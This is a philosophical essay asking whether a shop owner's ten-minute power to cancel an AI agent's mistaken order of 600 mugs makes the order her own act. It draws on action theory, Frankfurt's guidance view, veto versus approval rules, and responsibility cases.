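# Does the ability to stop an autonomous agent make its actions yours?

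## What it means to attribute a machine's act to a person

The philosophy of action studies how the things a person does differ from the things that merely happen to her or around her. Its standard examples are bodily, such as a raised arm, a pulled trigger or a hand that slips. AI agents, which are software systems that pursue a goal through many steps and act on the world without a human command for each step, are a harder case. The people who run them often control them only through the power to halt or veto what they do. That power might make the system's acts the person's own, make her answerable for them on some other ground, or do neither. Action theory, the theory of omissions, accounts of moral responsibility and the law are all relevant to the answer.

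Suppose Dana runs a kitchenware shop. An AI agent tracks her stock, compares suppliers and places orders from her account. She set it up with a short written brief to keep the shelves full, stay within the monthly budget and prefer suppliers who deliver within a week. She has not placed an order herself since. Whenever the agent orders something, her phone shows a notice, and she has ten minutes to cancel. She can also halt the agent at any time, but this does not affect orders whose ten minutes have passed. One day the agent orders 600 mugs from a supplier Dana has never dealt with, though the shop sells only about 40 mugs a month. The notice arrives at 10.02. Dana is free to look at it, but she does not cancel, and the order becomes final at 10.12.

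### Four questions about one order

Someone who asks whether the order was "hers" may be asking any of four things. The first is whether she is its author, meaning that placing the order counts as something she did. The second is whether she is responsible for it, which covers praise and the demand for a justification as well as blame. She can be responsible without being the author. The third is whether the order expresses her wishes, a relation philosophers call ownership, which can hold whoever produced the output. The fourth is whether she must pay, which depends on contract and the law.

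Small changes to the story show that whether Dana ordered the mugs, whether the order reflects her wishes, whether she is to blame and whether she owes the money are separate questions. Suppose Dana had typed the order herself and hit the zero key once too often. Then she alone ordered 600 mugs, but the order does not reflect her wishes and she deserves only slight blame for the slip. Suppose instead that the agent had ordered 60 mugs in exactly the glaze she would have picked. The order is just what she wanted, but her pleasure with it does not obviously make it something she did. Or suppose Dana saw the figure of 600, recognised the error at once and let the ten minutes run because her business partner would have to cover the loss. She is plainly to blame for something, but it remains open whether she ordered mugs or only let an order stand. And if Dana had been unconscious for those ten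 minutes, nobody would blame her for the order, yet the supplier might still have a good claim to its money, since the order came from her account.

In *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech*, Maslen and Rainey (2020) argue that responsibility for an utterance and ownership of it are distinct assessments. They consider people who cannot speak and for whom a device would turn brain signals into a synthetic voice, with a statistical language model contributing some of the words. Ownership concerns whether the content sufficiently represents the user, while her causal role in producing the utterance bears on responsibility. Payment is a third question, because a legal rule can require someone to cover a cost without settling whose act produced it.

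Authorship nonetheless has a special place among the four, because if the order was Dana's own act, the usual grounds for holding people responsible apply to her with little further argument. If it was not, anyone who wants to blame her needs other grounds, and some writers fear that for certain harms there are no grounds for holding any person responsible (they call this a responsibility gap). So it makes sense to begin with what an action is.

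### Mere behaviour, action and intentional action

Action theorists commonly sort what goes on with a person into three categories, and *Agentially Controlled Action*, a paper on how people control their movements, gives typical examples of each. Digestion and pupil dilation are mere behaviour, meaning that they happen in a person and some subsystem of her body produces them. Fiddling with one's hair is an action, something the person does, though she may not intend it. Writing a play is an intentional action. Philosophers disagree about the second category. Harry Frankfurt and others accept that there are actions nobody intends, whereas Donald Davidson held that every action is intentional under at least one description.

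The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry illustrates "under a description" with Davidson's own example. A man flips a switch, turns on the light and thereby alerts a burglar he knows nothing about. On Davidson's view, these are three descriptions of one action, which is intentional only under the first two. Alerting the burglar is still his action, because the same movement was intentional as a flipping of the switch. Joel Feinberg called this the accordion effect, because an act can be stretched to include its consequences. Dana's slip of the finger works the same way, since she typed intentionally and thereby ordered 600 mugs, which she did not intend.

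The agent's order fits none of the three classes neatly, because it is not a movement of Dana's body. If it is an action of hers, she must have performed it by doing something else, as a driver turns a car by turning the wheel. Many philosophers hold that every such action rests on a basic one, which the person does without doing anything further in order to do it. On that view, if Dana ordered the mugs, she did so by way of some basic action. There is no obvious candidate on Tuesday morning, since she pressed nothing between 10.02 and 10.12. One option is to attribute the order to her through her instructions, because she wrote the brief and switched the agent on in the spring. The other is to attribute it to her through an omission, by trying to treat her not pressing the button as something she did. Neither attribution follows merely from her having been able to cancel.

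### The causal theory and its deviant cases

According to the causal theory, the most widely accepted account of action, an event is an action if the right mental states cause it in the right way. The contemporary form of the theory goes back to a 1963 paper in which Davidson argued that a person's reason for acting consists of a desire and a belief, which together cause the action. For example, Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes that Gus will give him one. Later writers, and eventually Davidson himself, gave intention a central place as well. On the standard version, desire and belief together cause an intention, and the intention causes the body to move.

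Davidson's main argument that reasons cause actions applies to Dana's case. Suppose Larry also wanted a bottle of cream soda and knew that Gus sold it. He then had two reasons that would make sense of the visit, but he went for only one of them. According to Davidson, the difference can only be that one reason caused the visit and the other did not. Now suppose a street festival is coming, which gives Dana an excellent reason to buy 600 mugs, though she hasn't thought about it. The order matches a reason she has, but that reason played no part in producing it, so on the causal theory the match does nothing to make the order her act.

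The same reasoning counts, prima facie, against basing attribution on the cancel button, because an unused power is not one of the mental states that caused the order. A causal theorist could still start from the spring, when Dana intentionally switched the agent on, and use the accordion effect to extend her action to the mugs. Whether it extends that far, through a long series of choices the software made, is open to doubt. But even if it does, the attribution rests on her switching the agent on, and would be just as strong if the agent had no cancel button.

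Most of the theory's trouble comes from the clause "in the right way." Davidson himself gave the classic example. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would rid him of both. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen. His desire and belief caused the very movement they gave him reason to make, but he never chose to let go, and the loosening was something that happened to him. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. The same could happen to Dana. Suppose she sees the 600 mugs, thinks of how the loss would hurt her partner, and wants that to happen. She is so shaken to find she wants it that she drops the phone behind the counter and cannot reach it in time. Her wish explains why she did not cancel, but she did not decide to let the order through.

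In a second kind of deviant case, the person does act, but the result she wanted comes about in a way she never planned. In Davidson's example, a man shoots at an enemy and misses by a mile, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the enemy to death. The man fired intentionally and got the death he wanted, but it seems wrong to say that he killed his enemy intentionally. The same thing can happen to anyone who delegates to software. Suppose Dana writes in her brief that she wants more mugs by Friday, the agent misreads it and orders bowls, and a warehouse clerk sends mugs by mistake. Dana gets her mugs, partly because she wanted them.

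Philosophers have proposed several repairs. One requires that nothing come between the intention and the movement. Another requires that the movement be sensitive to circumstances. If the rope turned out to be sticky, a climber letting go on purpose would open his hands differently, whereas one letting go from nerves would not. For the wild pigs, the usual proposal is that the result must come about roughly as the person planned. Davidson thought that nobody could fully spell out the right way for an intention to cause an action, and Keil defends him on this point in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*. In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Di Nucci (2013) argues that all these cases trouble us because the person lacks control, over his own hands in one case and over a herd of pigs in the other. He concludes that a theory of action should start from control and give up on the causal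 history. He concedes that this doesn't follow automatically, since a defender of the causal theory may find another way to account for our intuitions about control.

The sensitivity test is useful in Dana's case even to someone who takes no side in that dispute. The test is whether the order would have been smaller if she had wanted fewer mugs. It might have been, if she had written a brief that mentioned quantities. But the cancel button only lets her choose between this order and no order.

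### Starting, steering and stopping

If control is what matters, we have to say which kind. Philosophical work on brain-computer interfaces offers a helpful way to distinguish kinds of control. These devices record signals from the brain and translate them into commands for a robotic arm, a wheelchair or a spelling program. Because the user's body may stay motionless throughout, philosophers could not rely on bodily movement to decide whether an act was the user's, and had to ask which parts of the process the user controls.

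- **Starting control** is the power to set a process off by a command. The user imagines moving her thumb, say, and the device picks the option she has tied to that thought. Many papers call this executory control.
- **Process control** is the power to steer a process while it runs. A wheelchair user who gives the command "right" again and again until she faces the door has it. One who selects "bathroom" and leaves the route to the machine does not, and a review of speech devices, *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs*, likens this second arrangement to an autopilot.
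- **Veto control** is the power to stop a process, without the power to start or steer it. In some designs the user has only to let her attention lapse.

How much each kind of control matters depends on the task. Maslen and Rainey argue that the choice of goal is the more important point of control for a device that moves things, while control over the process is more important for a speech device. This is because someone who wants the cup on the table seldom cares which path the arm takes, whereas a speaker usually cares about the words. Dana's orders fall somewhere in between. For most goods she cares only about what arrives and what it costs, but if she refuses on principle to deal with a certain supplier, how the agent fills her shelves matters to her too.

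The division matters because the technology is moving towards designs in which the user loses the first two kinds of control. Giving commands by concentrated thought is slow and tiring, so engineers hope to build devices that learn a user's habits, infer from her brain signals what she is about to want, and start and steer the movement themselves. The user could stop the movement, and in many designs that is all she could do. Paradoxically, the devices that serve a paralysed person best may be those that leave her the least to do.

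An AI agent can put its user in the same position as someone using a predictive brain interface. Dana did not command the order for 600 mugs, and she could not steer the agent while it compared suppliers and chose a quantity. She could only stop it. But a predictive interface works from signals in the user's own brain, so whatever it sets in motion comes at least partly from the user's present state of mind, whereas Dana's agent worked from stock figures, prices and a brief several months old. On the other hand, Dana wrote that brief in plain words and could have written a better one, while most people have less control over their brain signals.

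The answer also depends on what counts as the process. Dana has starting control over the whole scheme of automatic ordering, because she switched it on, but not over Tuesday's order. Saying that she "started it" can confuse the two. Her veto also has two levels. Cancelling removes one order and affects nothing else, while halting the agent stops every later order too, including the ones she wants, so a person may well hesitate to halt it.

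### Approval rules and veto rules

People who design such systems can use an approval rule, under which the agent acts only if a person says yes, or a veto rule, under which it acts unless she says no. Dana's agent runs under a veto rule. If it were set to an approval rule, it would draw up the order for 600 mugs, send it to her phone and wait for her answer.

The two rules can look alike on a screen, and an alert Dana would get the same mugs under both. But she might not respond, because she is asleep or serving a customer, or has left the phone in her coat. In that case the approval rule blocks the order and she gets no mugs, while the veto rule lets it through and she gets 600.

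The rules also differ in what an outsider can infer from a completed order. If orders need Dana's approval, a completed order shows that she pressed the button. She may have pressed it carelessly, but she did move, presumably with an intention, so the causal theory can be applied to her approving the order by pressing the button. If orders go through unless she vetoes them, a completed order shows only that she didn't press anything. She may have agreed, been indifferent, never seen the notice or had a flat battery. Her silence is poor evidence of what she thinks under either rule, since an order blocked for lack of approval doesn't show that she disliked it, but only under the veto rule does her silence result in a purchase.

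The label on an arrangement does not determine which rule is in force. If a message asks "Approve this order?" but the order goes through when nobody answers within ten minutes, the arrangement is a veto rule. Dana could also combine the two rules, requiring her own yes for anything above £500 and keeping only a veto below that. Saying that she "oversees" the agent's orders would then be misleading without specifying which orders, and under which rule.

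### Three meanings of "guidance"

Three literatures use the word "guidance" differently. For Frankfurt, a movement is under a person's guidance if she stands ready and able to correct it, even if she never does. In writing on brain-computer interfaces, "guidance control" usually means the power to steer a process while it runs, and the review of speech devices treats "guidance" and "process" control as the same thing. In their work on moral responsibility, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza use "guidance control" for a condition on responsible action, namely that the act comes from the agent's own mechanism and that this mechanism responds to reasons. These senses sometimes appear together, as when Di Nucci suggests that one might develop Frankfurt's idea in the direction of Fischer and Ravizza's.

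It is safest to reserve "guidance" for Frankfurt's condition, "process control" for the power to steer, and "reasons-responsive control" for Fischer and Ravizza's condition. The distinction matters in Dana's case. She has no process control over the mug order, since she cannot change the quantity or the supplier while the agent is at work. Whether she has reasons-responsive control depends largely on whether the software can count as a mechanism of her own, which is far from obvious. She comes closest to meeting Frankfurt's condition, because she stands ready to intervene, but the cancel button only lets her cancel the whole order, not reduce it from 600 mugs to 60.

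## The argument that being able to stop a process makes it one's own action

Several philosophers hold that standing ready to intervene in a movement can make it a person's own act. On the capacity view, being able to intervene is enough, whether or not the person ever does. If the same is true of a cancel button, then Dana ordered the 600 mugs, and we don't need to trace the order back to the brief she wrote in the spring. Her act would have taken place between 10.02 and 10.12, when she could have stopped the order.

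### The driver who never touches the controls

The view goes back to Harry Frankfurt's 1978 paper "The Problem of Action". Its best-known example is a car coasting downhill. Gravity alone moves the car, and the driver is satisfied with its speed and direction, so he never touches the wheel or the brake. Frankfurt holds that the car may still be moving under the driver's guidance, because the driver "was prepared to intervene if necessary" (quoted in Di Nucci, *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt*) and was in a position to do so more or less effectively.

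Most people would agree that the man in the car is driving, even though he does almost nothing that a causal theorist could point to while the car rolls. *Agentially Controlled Action* strengthens the example by supposing that any touch on the pedals or the wheel would have made a safe arrival less likely.

### Why Frankfurt looks at the movement and not at its causes

Frankfurt thought the causal theory was wrong to look for action in what happens before the movement. He argued this partly from deviant causal chains such as the climber's, which he thought one could construct for any causes a theorist picked out.

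Frankfurt also argued from what people know about their own actions, in a passage quoted in the lecture slides *Frankfurt's Further Objections to Causal Theories of Action*. If actions and mere happenings differ only in their causes and not in themselves, a woman raising her arm could not know from her awareness of what was going on at that moment that she was acting. She would have to rely on her understanding of what had caused the movement, which is hardly how people know that they are raising an arm. He adds that a person who acts is "in touch with" the movements of her body, in a way she is not when they occur without her making them. A theory that considers only earlier causes is compatible with her losing all connection with the movement as soon as it begins.

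A causal theorist can answer that intentions keep working after a movement starts. In the slides' example, an intention to swim the Channel keeps the swimmer going for as long as she has it, and if she drops it, she climbs into the boat. According to the slides, it is also doubtful that Davidson held the kind of theory that Frankfurt attacks. Frankfurt's objections are therefore strongest against a theory on which the mental causes stop operating before the movement begins. Dana's arrangement is rather like that, because her brief would go on steering the software even if she had changed her mind about the shop and forgotten to edit the brief.

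*Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders*, a companion set of slides, reconstructs a further argument step by step. A spider can be active or passive when its legs move, and Frankfurt thinks this is the same contrast as the one between a person's actions and what merely happens to her. Spiders do not form intentions or deliberate, so the contrast cannot consist in the presence of an intention, in spiders or in people. The claim that the contrast is the same in both is disputable. A causal theorist may grant that spiders act and still hold that human action is a richer kind of thing, with a different explanation.

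### From correction to guidance

Frankfurt bases his own account on purposive behaviour. Behaviour is purposive when something would correct its course if other forces interfered with it, and when the correction would have a different explanation from the interference. The second condition rules out lucky accidents. If a gust blows a leaf off a path, rebounds from a wall and blows the leaf back, the return is not a correction, because the same gust explains both movements.

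For Frankfurt, behaviour is purposive when certain causes would correct it if its success were in danger, even if no correction ever takes place. Purposive behaviour is not necessarily action, since a pupil adjusts to the light without the person guiding it. A movement is an action, on his account, when the person guides it.

Di Nucci requires only a readiness to intervene, because he thinks that requiring even some light activity, such as keeping watch, would make the account circular. If controlling a movement were one more thing the person did, then explaining action as controlled movement would explain doing by more doing. Guidance therefore has to be a passive form of control. He does not deny that actions have causes, or that guidance itself rests on causal mechanisms. He denies only that being caused by mental states with the right content is what makes a movement an action. On this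 account, the fact that the software produced Dana's order doesn't by itself prevent the order from being hers, any more than gravity prevents the driver from driving.

*Agentially Controlled Action* states the view, which it later rejects, as the claim that a movement is a controlled action if and only if the agent can intervene in a way that makes success more likely whenever success is under threat. This single condition classifies both awkward cases correctly. The climber could neither correct nor halt his trembling, so his letting go was not an action. The driver could have braked or steered, so he was acting.

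### What the later versions add

Mele's *Passive Action* describes someone who, unlike the driver, did not choose the journey. Members of a student fraternity lay Peter on a sled while he is asleep and push him off the top of a snowy hill. The wind wakes him. He could slide off, turn the sled sharply to end the ride, or take the handles and steer. He decides to lie still and pretend to be asleep so that the others will think the prank didn't bother him, though he is prepared to take over if there is a log in the way. No log appears, and he lets the sled run its course. The capacity view implies that the ride becomes something Peter does once he is alert enough to intervene, although the sled's path doesn't change at that moment.

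Alfred Mele defends the causal theory, and he suggests that in cases like the driver's a standing intention sustains the movement. Zhu's *Passive action and causalism* (2004) argues that this defence fails. Such an intention might even undermine the success of the action, since a driver could be so intent on a smooth descent that he keeps braking when he doesn't need to. Zhu describes action as a relation in which an agent guides and controls his bodily movements, and explains that relation by underlying structures and the functions they support. Zhu sees no need for a special causal power that only agents have. This adds to Frankfurt's view an account of what the capacity to guide one's movements consists in.

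In *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), Helen Steward counts a wider range of powers than Frankfurt, for whom the point of intervening is to keep a movement on course. She describes an ongoing capacity to prevent a motion, stop it, reverse it, change its direction or speed, or affect it in some other way. A dancer, for example, doesn't consciously supervise every detail of how she moves, and she may wish she could move better, but she could have brought the details under her direct supervision at any instant. Through this power, the dancer "settles" what happens with respect to her body. Steward explains in *Précis of A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2014) that she wanted a theory that covers the many things people do unthinkingly or out of habit, because choices and decisions are too rare to be the mark of agency.

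Steward also requires that an action originate with the agent. When a brick breaks a window, by contrast, the breakage originates with whatever propelled the brick. She concludes that nothing can settle an action in advance, and therefore that agency is incompatible with determinism. Di Nucci wants an account of guidance that avoids this commitment, and suggests treating the power to intervene as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass that never breaks.

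In *Intentional action first* (2013), Levy takes intentional action as basic, rather than analysing it into simpler parts as is usual, and uses it to explain the things people do without quite intending them, such as walking absent-mindedly. He holds that a person is performing an action at a given time if and only if she has, at that time, both the capacity and the opportunity "to intentionally stop and continue making the bodily movements involved". This definition is stricter than its predecessors because it ties the power to a particular moment, requires the power to continue as well as to stop, and requires opportunity as well as capacity. A pianist in a room with no piano, for example, has the capacity to play but no opportunity.

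These accounts cover action in general, including unintentional action. For intentional action, Di Nucci adds the condition that the person can reasonably be expected to know, or find out, what she is doing under the relevant description. *Agentially Controlled Action* retells his example of a man who returns a call to a number on his phone. In one version he doesn't recognise the number and is surprised to reach a friend. In the other he recognises it as his friend's. His fingers may move in the same way in both, but he calls his friend intentionally only in the second, because only then could he reasonably expect that dialling the number would reach his friend.

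Some readers share Frankfurt's dissatisfaction with the causal theory but reject this argument. Asma (2021), in *The Guidance Theory of Action*, finds the existing versions of the guidance theory problematic. She prefers to develop Frankfurt's other claim, that actions and mere movements differ in themselves, using Elizabeth Anscombe's work on intention.

### Dana's ten minutes

The argument that Dana ordered the mugs starts from the claim that an event can be someone's action even if she didn't start it and did nothing while it ran, as when other people pushed the sled or gravity moved the car. What matters is whether she was prepared to intervene and able to do so effectively. Dana seems to have been both, because of her notices and her cancel button. So she ordered the mugs in much the same sense that the driver drove down the hill.

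She clearly meets the effective-position requirement, at least from 10.02 to 10.12. Her button is, if anything, more reliable than a brake. She could have halted the agent before 10.02, though she would have had no particular reason to.

Dana's readiness is real but less straightforward than that of the driver in the hill example, which was never tested because nothing went wrong. A bad order arrived, and Dana did not correct it. If guidance means that the process *would* be corrected when in danger, her failure might seem to prove that she lacked it. A capacity theorist can reply, using Di Nucci's dispositions, that Dana may be disposed to cancel bad orders and still miss one on a busy morning, just as a fragile glass is still fragile if it survives a fall packed in straw. Frankfurt also allows for failures, since he says only that readiness "tends to ensure" success. But someone who misses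 nearly every notice is not ready in any useful sense, and none of the definitions specifies how many she may miss.

Frankfurt's driver can intervene to help his journey succeed, as when he brakes before a bend in order to go on driving, but Dana's button can only end the mug order. She is like a driver who has no steering wheel or accelerator, only a brake that ends the trip for good. Such a driver could still avoid a crash, but if the car began to drift, he couldn't bring it to where he was going.

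Cancelling the 600 mugs protects only a larger goal, such as keeping the shop stocked within its budget, because it saves the money and leaves Dana free to order 60 herself. So Frankfurt's condition fits the stocking of the shop much better than it fits Tuesday's order. A defender may say that the order was part of the stocking, as each turn of the wheel is part of a drive, but it does not follow that Dana did every part. Di Nucci discusses the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö's observation that even a deliberate kick at a ball contains many movements of the leg that "just happen". Similarly, restocking the shop could be Dana's action even if the order for 600 mugs just happened during it.

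Steward's version looks easier to satisfy, because it does not require the intervention to promote the movement's success. If any one of the powers on her list is enough, Dana meets the condition, since she can prevent the purchase. If the list describes the all-round control that a dancer has over her own limbs, Dana falls well short, because she has only one of the powers, and only over one stage of the process. More exactly, in terms of Steward's notion of settling, Dana could settle whether the order stood, but not that it would be for mugs, that there would be 600 of them, or which supplier would send them.

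Levy's definition is the hardest for her to meet. She can stop the order intentionally, but she cannot continue it. If the software had crashed at 10.05 and lost the order, she could only have placed a new one. She could have let the order run on purpose, but Levy's wording concerns continuing to *make* movements, and she was making none. His reference to a particular time is also a problem. She could cancel throughout the ordering if it went on until 10.12, but only afterwards if it took place at 10.02. Whether she was acting would then depend on when an order counts as complete, which is a detail of the software's design.

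Zhu's relation, read literally, holds only between an agent and his bodily movements. The idea behind it may apply more widely, because a notice, a timer and a button do form a structure with a function. But that function is to block orders, and it doesn't let Dana shape them.

As for Di Nucci's knowledge condition, Dana did not know at 10.05 that she was buying 600 mugs, if that is what she was doing. But his condition also covers what a person could be expected to find out, and the figure was on her phone. If she counts as acting at all, she might therefore count as having intentionally ordered 600 mugs that she had never thought about. That is an odd result. Di Nucci accepts that people do things intentionally without having thought about every detail. He remarks that a man who kicks a ball could not have known that he would lift his leg by exactly 12 centimetres, and yet, if asked, would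 not deny that he had somehow meant to, since the kick required it. Dana would deny having meant to order 600 mugs, and rightly, because keeping the shelves full did not require it. (How much people who supervise software can in practice find out is a separate matter.)

### What the view must assume about the machine

The examples in these definitions are of people moving their own bodies, except for Frankfurt's car, which he uses as an analogy for the body. He says that the car's movement occurs under the driver's guidance, and then that "similarly" the mechanisms that stand ready to affect a bodily movement may never have occasion to do so. *Agentially Controlled Action* takes him to mean that the driver is acting. That is the natural reading, but his theory of action is about what people do with their bodies. Others have gone further. Di Nucci, for example, speaks of guidance over a bullet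 in flight, in a case about a hidden onlooker who could deflect it.

Extending the view to Dana's agent first requires assuming that power over an event in the world can play the same role as power over one's limbs, even when the person learns of the event only after the choices have been made. The driver feels the car's speed and sees the bend coming. This closeness matters to Frankfurt, and it makes it fairly easy to think of the driver as in touch with the car's movement, whereas Dana only receives one line of text at the end.

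One must also assume that the person's attitude toward what is happening doesn't matter. The examples that make the capacity view attractive include such an attitude. The driver is satisfied with how the car is rolling, and Peter has weighed his options and chosen to lie still. A critic can say that we call the coasting and the sledding things they do because of this satisfaction or choice, not because they could intervene. Dana had no view of the mug order, because she had not looked at it. A defender of the capacity view has to say that she would be its author all the same, and the examples of the driver and Peter offer little support for that claim.

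The hardest assumption concerns the machine's own corrections. Gravity does not compensate for obstacles, but Dana's agent does so all the time. If a supplier runs out of stock, it finds another, and if prices rise, it changes the order to stay within the budget. By Frankfurt's definition this is purposive behaviour, because it is guided by a mechanism that is ready to compensate for interference. He would count it as Dana's action only if that guidance were her own, and the software seems at least as distinct from her as the reflex that adjusts her pupils.

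A defender could reply that the software is part of Dana's own equipment for acting, like a practised skill. But a skill is hers because she acquired it and can take over its exercise at any point, and she can do neither with the way the agent picks suppliers. A defender could instead allow one process to have two guides. Di Nucci accepts this for the bullet, where he thinks the gunman and the onlooker may both have guidance, and so may both have killed the victim. In the case of the mugs, Dana's button would then give her a share in what the software steers, which raises the question of who or what holds the other share. Frankfurt cannot exclude the software just because it lacks intentions, since his spiders lack them too, though he was writing about living creatures and gives no test for machines. The lecture slides list two problems that his account leaves unsolved, namely what guidance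 is and when it is attributable to an agent.

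## Cases in which the ability to stop seems to attribute too much

The capacity view makes action depend on what a person could interrupt, but people can interrupt many things they do not seem to be doing. A person can hold her breath, a driving instructor can brake while his pupil drives, and several people besides Dana could have stopped the order for 600 mugs. If the power to intervene were enough, every breath would be an action, the instructor would be driving, and all those people would have ordered the mugs.

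### Breathing

*Agentially Controlled Action* bases its main argument against the capacity view on ordinary breathing. Most of the time a person breathes without doing anything about it. Sensors in the brainstem and near the heart and neck monitor the blood, chiefly its carbon dioxide. When the readings drift too far, a control centre in the brainstem adjusts the depth and rhythm of the breath through the diaphragm and the muscles of the ribs and abdomen. At other times she breathes actively, to recover after a run, to begin meditating or to make a dramatic pause in a speech. Active breaths generally use the same muscles and can draw on the same sensors, but they also involve the motor cortex, a region associated with voluntary movement.

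A woman reading a newspaper can switch from passive to active breathing whenever she likes. If her oxygen runs low, she feels out of breath and can help by breathing more deeply. She meets Frankfurt's condition because she is ready and able to correct the process. She also meets Levy's, since she can stop and continue at will, and Di Nucci's, since she can be expected to notice when her breathing fails. All three versions therefore count the breaths she takes while reading as her actions. Yet writers on both sides of the dispute, including Di Nucci, use ordinary breathing as a standard example of something that is not an action.

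Someone who thinks the ability to stop a process makes it one's action could accept that automatic breaths are actions, but this has awkward consequences. People sometimes wake because they are struggling to breathe and then take over their breathing, so a sound sleeper might count as acting all night. Someone who has nearly drowned loses the power to override her breathing for a while, so her lifelong act of breathing would pause and later resume. The brainstem and spinal cord can produce ordinary breathing on their own, yet the same breathing would become an action once a person gained the power to override it, even if she never used that power.

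Without the cancel button, Dana's agent would have ordered the same mugs from the same supplier at the same price. On the capacity view, adding the button makes the order something she did, although the button changed nothing about how the order came about.

How much the breathing example proves depends on where one draws the line between what a person does and what merely happens. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that philosophers have tended to take human intentional action as their model, which makes it difficult to give a positive account of simpler kinds of agency. Someone who started from simpler behaviour might find a kind of agency in breathing too. But that agency might belong to the organism or one of its parts, and on the capacity view breathing must be something the person does.

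Di Nucci and Levy both saw that movements such as blinking might be a problem, and they reply that our control over them is too limited. Di Nucci points out that we can put off blinking for a while but not indefinitely, and that the same is true of breathing, unless killing oneself counts as controlling one's breath. Levy calls our control over blinking limited and unstable, and treats swallowing as an in-between case.

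*Agentially Controlled Action* answers that our control over ordinary actions is limited too, since nobody can hold an arm up indefinitely. It adds that we can hold back some passive processes without a reflex eventually taking over. People can hold back a swallow as long as nothing foreign is in the mouth, and patients with a fear of swallowing, often after a traumatic event, avoid it for long periods. A determined person could perhaps control his posture deliberately for the rest of his life, though he would be miserable. Ordinary swallows and small shifts of posture are still not actions, and the limits on our control cannot explain why they aren't.

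The clinical evidence shows only that people can avoid swallowing for a long time, and the posture example is a thought experiment. But the argument requires just one passive process that a person could override about as fully as she can refrain from eating, and swallowing comes close. Appealing to limited control would not help with Dana's case anyway, because she can cancel every order the agent ever places and nothing overrides her. If breathing failed to be an action only because our control over it is limited, the mug order would be more clearly hers than her own breathing.

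Another reply is that passive and active breathing are different movements, so the power to breathe actively is not a power over passive breathing. But the two can share a goal, a source of information and a set of muscles. They differ in their cause, and Frankfurt's followers cannot appeal to that difference because they hold that causal history does not decide what counts as an action.

*Agentially Controlled Action* argues that requiring awareness of the power to intervene also does not solve the problem of ordinary breathing. If the person must have this power explicitly in mind, the requirement excludes passive breathing, but it also excludes an experienced driver's gear change, which she controls without thinking about how she would correct a mistake. If she only needs to be able to call the power to mind when she needs it, the requirement does not exclude passive breathing, because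 everyone is aware in that sense of being able to take a breath.

The dilemma concerns only awareness of one's power to intervene. A capacity theorist could instead require that the person attend to the process itself, as the coasting driver watches the road. This would exclude ordinary breathing. But attending is something a person does while the movement goes on, so the theorist would no longer be claiming that an unused power is enough.

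Dana's agent works rather like the system that controls breathing. It tracks the stock, compares the level with the target in her brief, and places orders to close the gap. But shortness of breath comes when breathing is failing and is hard to ignore, whereas Dana's phone shows the same kind of notice for 40 mugs as for 600. She cannot tell from the notices when she needs to intervene, which counts against treating the agent's orders as her acts.

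### The intervener who never intervenes

In 1969, nine years before his paper on action, Frankfurt published an argument against the principle that nobody is morally responsible for an act he could not have avoided. Di Nucci retells his example with a murder. Black wants Jones to kill Smith but would rather keep this hidden. Black is an excellent judge of what Jones is about to decide, and if Jones were going to spare Smith, Black would manipulate Jones's brain and nerves to make him kill Smith. Jones decides to kill Smith for his own reasons and does so, so Black never intervenes. Frankfurt concludes that Jones is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black, although he could not have done otherwise.

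Frankfurt was interested in Jones, but the example also raises the question of what Black did. Like the man in the coasting car, Black was prepared to intervene if necessary and able to do so effectively. He had more power than Dana, since she could only have ended the order, while he could have brought about the killing. Di Nucci remarks in a footnote, without pursuing the point, that on the guidance view Black seems to take part even when he does nothing, because he can still intervene in, correct or inhibit what Jones does.

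Di Nucci's main argument concerns the version in which Black takes over, where the guidance view gives a sensible answer. Jones has lost control of his movements, so the killing is Black's act, just as a beating is the policeman's act, not the baton's. Di Nucci infers that Frankfurt's two papers conflict. The 1969 example needs Jones to kill Smith whether or not Black intervenes, and on the 1978 account of action, Jones does not kill Smith if Black takes over. But the same account also gives Black a part in the killing when he leaves Jones alone.

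Definitions that rely on the power to stop may also give the wrong result about Jones himself. Levy's definition requires an opportunity to stop, which Jones arguably lacks because Black would override him as soon as he was about to change his mind. Read strictly, the definition implies that Jones was not acting when he murdered someone for his own reasons.

In *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* (1997), Fischer describes a less extreme case. A driver turns right in a driving-school car with dual controls. The instructor does nothing, but he would have made the car go right if the driver had shown any sign of steering elsewhere. Fischer says the driver controls the car but does not have control *over* it, because it would have gone right whatever she tried. In *Precis of My Way* (2010), he argues more generally that moral responsibility depends on how events actually unfolded. On this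 view, what a standby intervener would have done does not affect moral responsibility.

Fischer asks whether the driver is responsible and does not discuss what the instructor did. But his distinction can also describe the instructor, who has some control over the car without controlling it. The capacity view rules out that description and implies that the instructor also turned right. If so, a learner who took her driving test beside an examiner with a second brake would not have driven by herself, and the test could not show that she is able to.

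A capacity theorist could reply that guidance makes only a person's own bodily movements her actions. Black has power over Jones's body, and the instructor has power over a car his pupil is steering, so neither would count as acting. This restriction fits Frankfurt's theory, but it doesn't solve the problem of breathing, and it also excludes Dana. A theorist who extends guidance beyond the body to include her then needs another reason to exclude Black and the instructor.

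Black wanted Smith dead and was ready to force the killing. That is enough to explain why we think badly of him, though it may also make the result seem more acceptable in his case. The driving instructor has no such wishes, and it is much harder to believe that being ready to intervene made the turn the instructor's own action.

### Four parties who could have stopped the order

At 10.05, Dana and three others could have stopped the mug order. Her colleague has the same app on his phone, with the same notices and the same button. The company that hosts the agent can suspend it, and the bank can refuse the payment. Each of the four could have stopped the order alone, and none did. If the ability to stop an action is enough to make it yours, then Dana, her colleague, the hosting company and the bank all ordered 600 mugs.

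Two people can share an action. When they carry a piano downstairs together, each takes some of the weight and adjusts to the other. But in this case none of the four contributed anything during those ten minutes, and they may not even have known of one another.

A defender can shorten the list, because Frankfurt requires more than the ability to stop an agent. The person must also be prepared to intervene if necessary. The bank would intervene over fraud, and the hosting company over unpaid bills or attacks on its servers. Neither would intervene because a shop had too many mugs, so neither was making sure that Dana's restocking succeeded.

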